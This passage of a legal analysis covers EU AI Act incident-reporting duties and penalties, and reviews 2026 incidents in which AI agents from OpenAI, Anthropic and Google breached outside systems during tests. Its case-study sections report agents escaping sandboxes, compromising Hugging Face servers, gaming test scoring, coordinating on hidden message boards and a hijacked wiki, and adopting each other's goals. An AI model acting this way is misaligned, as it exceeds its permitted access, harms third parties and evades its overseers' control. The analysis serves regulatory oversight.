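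This uncertainty does not affect providers that report to the AI Office, because Article 75c(4) allows the Office to impose the fines in Article 99(4) for infringing any applicable provision, "including those not listed" there. Deployers also face a clear penalty, because Article 99(4) covers their duties under Article 26, which include informing the provider and the authority about a serious incident. An employer that does not report a discriminatory recruitment filter therefore faces a more certain fine than the company that made it.

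| Failure | Maximum fine | Maximum for a large company with turnover of €2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Late report on a model under Article 55 | 3% of turnover or €15 million | €60 million |
| Late report to the AI Office on a high-risk system | 3% or €15 million | €60 million |
| Late report to a national authority | National law; 3% or €15 million if the delay also breaches Article 16 | Depends on national law, or €60 million |
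| Deployer fails to pass on a serious incident | 3% or €15 million | €60 million |
| Misleading reply to a request about an AI system | 1% or €7.5 million | €20 million |
| Misleading information about a model | 3% or €15 million | €60 million |

The higher of the two figures applies to large companies, while Article 99(6) sets the lower one as the limit for small and medium-sized companies. The Omnibus extended this lower limit to somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps. Article 101 has no lower limit for smaller firms. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €300,000 under Article 99(4), but in theory up to €15 million under Article 101 as the provider of a model, although the fine would have to be proportionate.

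Article 99(5) penalises incorrect, incomplete or misleading information only when it is given "in reply to a request", so it does not cover an incident report, which a provider files without one. An authority that doubts a report should therefore ask the provider to confirm the important facts, because a false answer would fall under Article 99(5). Article 101 is worded more loosely and may cover a misleading report on a model even if nobody requested it.

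In addition to any fine, the AI Office may reclaim the full cost of its supervision and enforcement, including staff, from a company that broke the rules. Member States may give their authorities the same right. If a company refuses to submit to an inspection or carry out an order concerning an AI system, the Office can impose daily payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. For a company with annual turnover of €3.65 billion, that would be up to €500,000 a day. Article 101 mentions periodic payments when it explains how to set the amount, but does not expressly allow the Commission to impose them on model providers.

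### Whether liability discourages early reports

A report can reveal a breach that the authority would otherwise have missed. The forms state that filing is not an admission, but Article 14(5) of the market surveillance regulation lets an authority use any document or statement as evidence in its investigation. Victims may also want the report, since the EU's new product liability directive covers software and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence.

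A legal duty to report does not remove the incentive to stay silent that Wei and Heim describe in voluntary systems. Suppose a company's report would expose a breach that carries a €10 million fine, which the authority would reduce to €6 million because the company came forward. If the company stays silent and the authority finds out, the company pays €15 million, which includes €5 million for failing to report. Silence is cheaper on average if the risk of discovery is below 40%.

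Article 99(7) encourages reporting by requiring authorities to consider whether the company itself reported the infringement and how far it cooperated. It sets no fixed discount, so a company's lawyers cannot tell in advance how much an early report would reduce a fine. Article 101 does not mention self-reporting.

The risk of discovery probably matters more. Deployers of high-risk systems must tell the authority about serious incidents they identify, so a customer may report an incident that the provider has not. Developers of general-purpose models face no comparable check, because businesses that use a model have no duty to report its incidents to the AI Office. Employees can also alert the authorities. Article 87 of the Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report infringements, which protects them against dismissal and other retaliation.

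That protection is for individuals and does not protect the company from the consequences of its own report. A company may have a limited right not to incriminate itself. In competition cases, the Court of Justice has held since *Orkem* (1989) that the Commission can require facts and documents from a company but cannot make it admit an infringement. If the Court applied the same principle here, a provider would still have to describe what its system did but would not have to admit that it broke the law.

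### What the public can see

The Act does not require authorities to publish incident reports or statistics about them. Article 78 obliges the authorities and the Commission to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information. Under Article 17 of the market surveillance regulation, national authorities must make public any information they consider relevant to protecting users, so they can warn people about a dangerous system without releasing the provider's report.

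The public is more likely to learn of an incident when an authority acts on it. If a company fails to correct a dangerous product and the authority has to ban or recall it, the authority must inform the public. The AI Office must publish its non-compliance decisions about AI systems, with the company's name and any penalty. Article 101 does not require the Commission to publish its fines on model providers, which it communicates to the AI Board "as appropriate". Member States report their fines to the Commission every year, but these figures would not measure how often AI systems caused harm.

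Under the EU's rules on access to documents, a journalist or researcher could ask the AI Office for a report. The Office could refuse the request in order to protect commercial interests or an ongoing investigation, and it would often have good grounds.

The draft guidance lists transparency and public trust among the aims of incident reporting, and this much secrecy serves neither. Everhart and colleagues could measure late reporting of medical device incidents because the American data included the relevant dates. Without similar data, nobody outside the authorities could measure late reporting under Article 73. The Commission could publish the number of reports, the type of harm and the time each provider took to file, without naming companies or revealing how their systems work.

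## How the rules worked in the incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. Outside researchers also found that OpenAI's agents had used two websites in unauthorised ways. All three companies have signed the Code, so its five-day reporting deadline applies to any of these events that was a serious cybersecurity breach. The five days start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the companies have published few of the dates needed to check whether they met the deadline.

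| Incident | When it happened | When the company became aware | What the AI Office received | End of the five-day limit, if it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Notice before the announcement of 21 July, and a report on an unknown date | 25 July |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | April onwards | Between 23 and 30 July | Notice before the announcement of 30 July | Between 28 July and 4 August |
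| OpenAI's agents and a German wiki | 11 May–2 July | Unknown, but no later than 5 September | Accounts conflict | 10 September at the latest |
| OpenAI's agents and RubyGems | May | Unknown, but no later than 18 September | No formal report by 18 September | 23 September at the latest |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | Unknown | Unknown, but no later than 18 September | Unknown | 23 September at the latest |

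### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that the company did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on these models left their isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of a group of servers.

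Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on Sunday 19 July and concluded the next day that it was likely related to the attack on Hugging Face. The Code's five-day deadline runs from suspicion "with reasonable likelihood", so it started on 20 July and ended on Saturday 25 July. OpenAI had not yet connected the activity to Hugging Face on 19 July, though a strict reader might count from that day.

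OpenAI seems to have met this deadline. According to The Indian Express, Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before the incidents became public. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, so it must have told the Commission by then. The public did not know this at the time. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complaining on 30 July that Europe had met the attack with silence.

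An initial report must contain seven of the nine items in Measure 9.2, so it is more than an informal notice. Euractiv confirms that OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office but gives no date. OpenAI had most of the required information in time for an initial report. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named the victim and one of the models, outlined the chain of events and described its response.

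A week later, OpenAI added that the agents had also used accounts on four other online services. The intermediate report with these new facts was due by 18 August if OpenAI filed its initial report on 21 July, or by 22 August if it waited until 25 July. OpenAI published its full findings on 26 August, so the AI Office should have received at least one update before then, unless OpenAI had already resolved the incident.

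### What the investigation found

OpenAI's explanation of the attack changed as it investigated. In July, it wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that most agents already had the correct answers by the time of the break-in. Some agents had read online that the test also checks how a model reached its answer, and their written reasoning shows that many continued the attack for this reason. OpenAI's own version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

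In a report published the same day, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, similarly found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal answers. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published under their own names, but their account isn't fully independent of OpenAI's, because OpenAI had arranged the outside assessment and used it in its own analysis.

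OpenAI identified four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the incident. The agents cheated to get higher scores, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated through unauthorised channels and adopted goals from one another.

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. This is strong evidence of a connection, but it does not prove that the agents attacked Hugging Face because they could not solve their tasks. Agents also spend longer on hard tasks, which gives them more time to find the message board. OpenAI could test the first explanation by repeating the exercise in a sealed environment, giving some agents an acceptable way to give up, and comparing how often each group tries to break out.

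The evidence about training is weaker. OpenAI searched old records and found that attempts to probe the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which the company says "may have contributed" to the attack. After learning what had happened, OpenAI adjusted its monitoring tool to find this kind of behaviour, so the results do not show that it could have spotted the pattern in the spring.

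OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It concluded in its technical report that the guardrails in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe. The absence of these guardrails therefore probably contributed to the incident, but detection alone might not have prevented it, because OpenAI's staff had already seen several warnings and let the tests continue.

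### The earlier warnings

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and tightened its security, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July, the agents had internet access and a new message board.

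OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

The discovery on 5 July may have started a separate reporting deadline. The agents' takeover of the internal service was a security breach, and OpenAI had known since 27 June that the test was causing unusual activity there. If the breach was serious, the report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents compromised Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that the breach was not serious because it was confined to the company's own research systems, had harmed no outsider and appeared to be under control. The Code does not define a "serious" breach, so either position is arguable. A report filed on time would probably still have been too late to prevent the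 attack, but the AI Office would have known about the danger beforehand.

These events also expose a gap in the Code, which refers to the awareness of "the Signatory" without specifying whose knowledge counts. If a company counted as aware only once its senior managers knew, poor internal communication would give it more time to report. A more sensible rule would count the knowledge of the staff whose job is to detect and handle incidents. Under that rule, the alert of 27 June would count as awareness, but an odd log entry that one engineer noticed in passing might not.

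OpenAI preserved important evidence, although the Code has no rule against altering a model after an incident. On 5 July, it saved the compromised service's storage before rebuilding the service. Later that month, it deactivated and encrypted the research model instead of deleting it. An investigator can still test the model that caused most of the damage.

### Anthropic's three breaches

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing its past tests. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that the company checked more than 140,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the production systems of outside organisations. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic made all three public on 30 July.

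Because the five-day limit runs from awareness of a breach, the deadline for a breach in April fell at the end of July or later. Anthropic may therefore have met every deadline in the Code, although the AI Office heard of the first breach about three months after it happened. If the limit ran from the breach, the first report would have been due by 5 May at the latest.

The public dates do not establish whether Anthropic reported on time. The Commission has said only that it was informed before the announcement on 30 July. If Anthropic found the first breach on 23 July, its report was due by 28 July, and a first notice on 29 July would have been a day late. If it found nothing before 25 July, any report filed before the announcement was on time.

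A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of a breach rewards companies that do not look for breaches, though it is fair in the sense that no company can report one it has not discovered. Anthropic started its review after a competitor's models had broken into another company, and without that attack the breach in April might have gone undiscovered. Small spot checks would have been unlikely to find the breaches. If each occurred in a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of them.

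The Code partly addresses this problem. In Measure 9.1, Signatories commit to considering ways to identify serious incidents, such as following media reports and making it easier for outsiders to report problems. But the measure sets no deadline for companies to review their test records. A duty to check internet traffic from every cybersecurity test within a week, for example, would have revealed the April breach much sooner.

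Google's case is harder still to assess. On 18 September, the company said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the model had guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise. Without the dates of the test, the discovery of the intrusion and any notice to the AI Office, outsiders cannot tell whether Google met its deadline.

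### The German wiki and RubyGems

From 11 May to 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a message board. ABC Color reports that four researchers counted 14,666 edits, which they attributed to 3,103 agents. The agents stored results and left each other links and answers, and some tried to exploit security flaws in the site. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

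The researchers published their findings on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly. The date it first learned of the episode remains unknown.

News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki episode to the AI Office. On 7 September, ABC Color quoted Commission spokesman Regnier as saying that the Commission knew of the incident and had received an incident report from OpenAI. Infobae connected OpenAI's report to the wiki. On 18 September, however, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the attack on Hugging Face but not the wiki episode.

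Regnier's statement is compatible with both versions. In the remarks quoted, he did not name the incident the report covered, and he declined to say when the report had arrived. He may have meant the Hugging Face report, which the Commission already had by then. Alternatively, OpenAI may have reported the wiki episode in early September, and Euractiv may have relied on older information, since it linked the claim to an article from earlier that month. The first explanation is more likely because Euractiv repeated the claim eleven days after Regnier spoke. The Commission does not appear to have clarified the point.

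It is also doubtful whether OpenAI had to report the wiki episode. Thousands of unwanted edits to a dormant website are a nuisance, and a failed attempt to exploit a security flaw is only a near miss. If an agent did break into the site, the five-day limit could apply, but only if the breach was serious. If the edits seriously harmed the owner's property, OpenAI would have had fifteen days to report.

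The RubyGems incident also took place in May. RubyGems is an online registry from which programmers download software. On 11 September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted it and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claims about security flaws.

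A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI but had not received a formal incident report. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to submit a report that the Act required, but the Commission's statement does not establish this. A missing report is a breach only if the incident was serious and the reporting deadline had passed.

If OpenAI first learned of the incident from the researchers on 11 September, the five-day limit ended on 16 September, two days before Euractiv's article. If it learned later, the limit may not have passed when the article appeared. If its security team had known since May, the report was months late. The limit applies only if there was a serious breach, which OpenAI's account would rule out.

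Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly, because the one incident it is known to have reported was the worst. The Code's treatment of near misses somewhat supports that reading. But when a company and outside researchers disagree about whether an attack succeeded, only the company has the complete logs. OpenAI could have filed a short initial report that described the claim and recorded the attack's success as unknown. This would have taken little effort and given the AI Office a basis for requesting the logs.

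The timing also affects what the Commission can punish, because it could not fine model providers before 2 August 2026. EU law generally does not allow penalties for conduct that carried none at the time, so the Commission would struggle to fine a company for a report that was overdue in July but arrived before August. That difficulty would not apply to a required report still missing in September, because the failure continued after the power to fine began.

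### OpenAI's own reporting framework

After the wiki episode became public, OpenAI promised rules for disclosing what it calls misalignment, meaning unexpected and unwanted behaviour by its models. It announced the framework on 16 September and disclosed further cases at the same time. Euractiv describes it as an internal framework meant to speed up incident reporting. According to Infobae, OpenAI planned for it to cover behaviour that emerges in training, evaluation or deployment, and hoped other developers would use it too.

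The framework could reveal many events that neither the Act nor the Code requires a company to report, because it covers misalignment even when it has harmed no one. If OpenAI had published what its team saw in late May, for example, other developers could have checked whether their own agents were doing the same.

However, OpenAI wrote these rules and can change them, and disclosure under them does not replace a report to the AI Office. A blog post can omit details that Measure 9.2 requires, such as the evidence of the model's involvement. Staff may also treat an event as misalignment under the company's own rules without asking whether it is a serious incident under the Code. OpenAI could avoid this by putting both questions on the same internal form and recording the date someone first answered them.

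### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The wording of the AI Act gives companies a strong argument that it does not apply to models still in development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On this reading, a prototype that a company never releases is not a general-purpose AI model, and Article 55 does not require anyone to report what it does.

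Hardwareluxx reports that legal experts consider the Act inapplicable to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents for a similar reason. Küsters also relies on Article 2(8). Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation built around the moment a product reaches the market, so it is hard to apply to a model that affected real systems without being released.

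The Commission has answered this objection in two ways. It told Soares that providers' duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Regnier says the Act can be enforced from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Under the first answer, the duties always apply during development, whereas the second makes enforcement depend on the consequences.

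Article 55(1)(b) supports the first position because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its release and use. A duty to mitigate development risks would make little sense if it began only after development ended. But the reporting duty is in point (c), which does not mention development. Both points also bind only providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, so a company could still argue that its prototype does not meet the definition of such a model.

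The second position has less basis in the text. Article 2(8) does not say that the exemption ends when a test affects the EU market. The Act defines systemic risk partly by its impact on that market, but this definition covers the risks providers must manage, not the activities the law applies to. The Commission's stronger argument is that the exemption exists to let researchers experiment before their work can affect the public, and that this reason no longer applies once a model has broken into another company's servers.

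The exception in Article 2(8) for testing in real-world conditions does not seem to cover an escaped agent, even though the agent is acting in the real world. Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather reliable data, and OpenAI did not plan to test its agents on Hugging Face. This result would be odd, because a company that tests openly in the real world would have to follow the Act while one that loses control of a laboratory test would not.

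The Hugging Face attack is an easier case for the Commission than this debate suggests, because some of the agents ran on a released model. In its July statement, OpenAI contrasted GPT-5.6 Sol with a "pre-release" model, which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. Agents running on it copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The exemption covers activity before a model is placed on the market, so it probably does not cover tests of a model that customers can already buy. Whether it applies to the Claude and Gemini models also depends on which of them were on sale in the EU at the time.

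Bastians and Herbosch could be right that this attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If the unreleased research model had acted alone in this attack, the Commission would have lost its simplest argument. Companies could also keep their most capable models for internal use for longer, and the reporting duty would then be least clear for the models most likely to escape.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, its lead negotiator on the AI Act, say that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. They said this while criticising the EU for abandoning separate rules on liability for AI. Benifei has also said that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs. This seems compatible with the first statement, because when he listed those powers for Soares, he referred to restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the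 EU market".

Recalling the research model in the Hugging Face attack would achieve nothing, because OpenAI never released it and has already deactivated it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that companies can say they have shut down one model and moved to another. He would prefer regulators to specify measures that prevent a repeat, such as restricting internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. But if the Act does not apply to tests, the Commission could not impose such measures on a company that refused.

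The dispute should make little difference to whether Signatories report, because the Code covers a model's whole lifecycle. OpenAI and Anthropic both informed the Commission about their test incidents. The dispute would matter if the Commission tried to fine a company for not reporting, and the Court of Justice might then have to decide whether the Act applied.

### What the AI Office has asked the companies

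The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other concerned safety and security, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models.

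In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on outside organisations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Constantin (*‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026) relays further details from Euronews but notes that they have not been independently verified. According to this account, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

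These may be the same requests that the AI Office sent in August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the first requests to developers of the most advanced models covered security, external evaluations and the monitoring of how people use the models. They included questions about whether companies run their models in environments the models can't escape. Hardwareluxx lists the same three topics for the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

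Hardwareluxx reports that the AI Office wants detailed information about the incidents themselves, so the Office may have asked whether they were reported on time, even though this is not one of the three topics. To judge that, the Office would need to know when the first internal alerts came, who saw them, and when somebody connected each event to a model. OpenAI has published much of this information for the Hugging Face attack but not for the wiki or RubyGems incidents.

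According to Hardwareluxx, it is unclear whether the companies received simple requests or formal decisions. This has limited importance because Mondaq describes that distinction for requests about AI systems, whereas requests to model providers fall under Article 91. That article requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline for the reply, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

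The AI Office can use a request for information to find out whether there is anything to pursue, so a company that receives one may have complied with every rule. As of mid-October 2026, the Commission had not found either company in breach of the Act or imposed any sanctions. It is unclear whether the requests have led to anything further since then.

To prove that a report was late, the Commission would have to show that the Act covered the test, that the incident was serious, and that the company knew about it long enough before reporting to make the delay undue. The Commission has the best evidence of awareness for the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI seems to have given notice within a day of making the connection. It may have a stronger case over RubyGems, though it would first have to prove that a serious breach occurred.

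If the companies' answers are not enough, evaluating their models could take time. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export controls, and that an EU official thinks similar problems could arise again. The AI Office employs about 125 people, which Benifei and Pandit both consider too few for its work.
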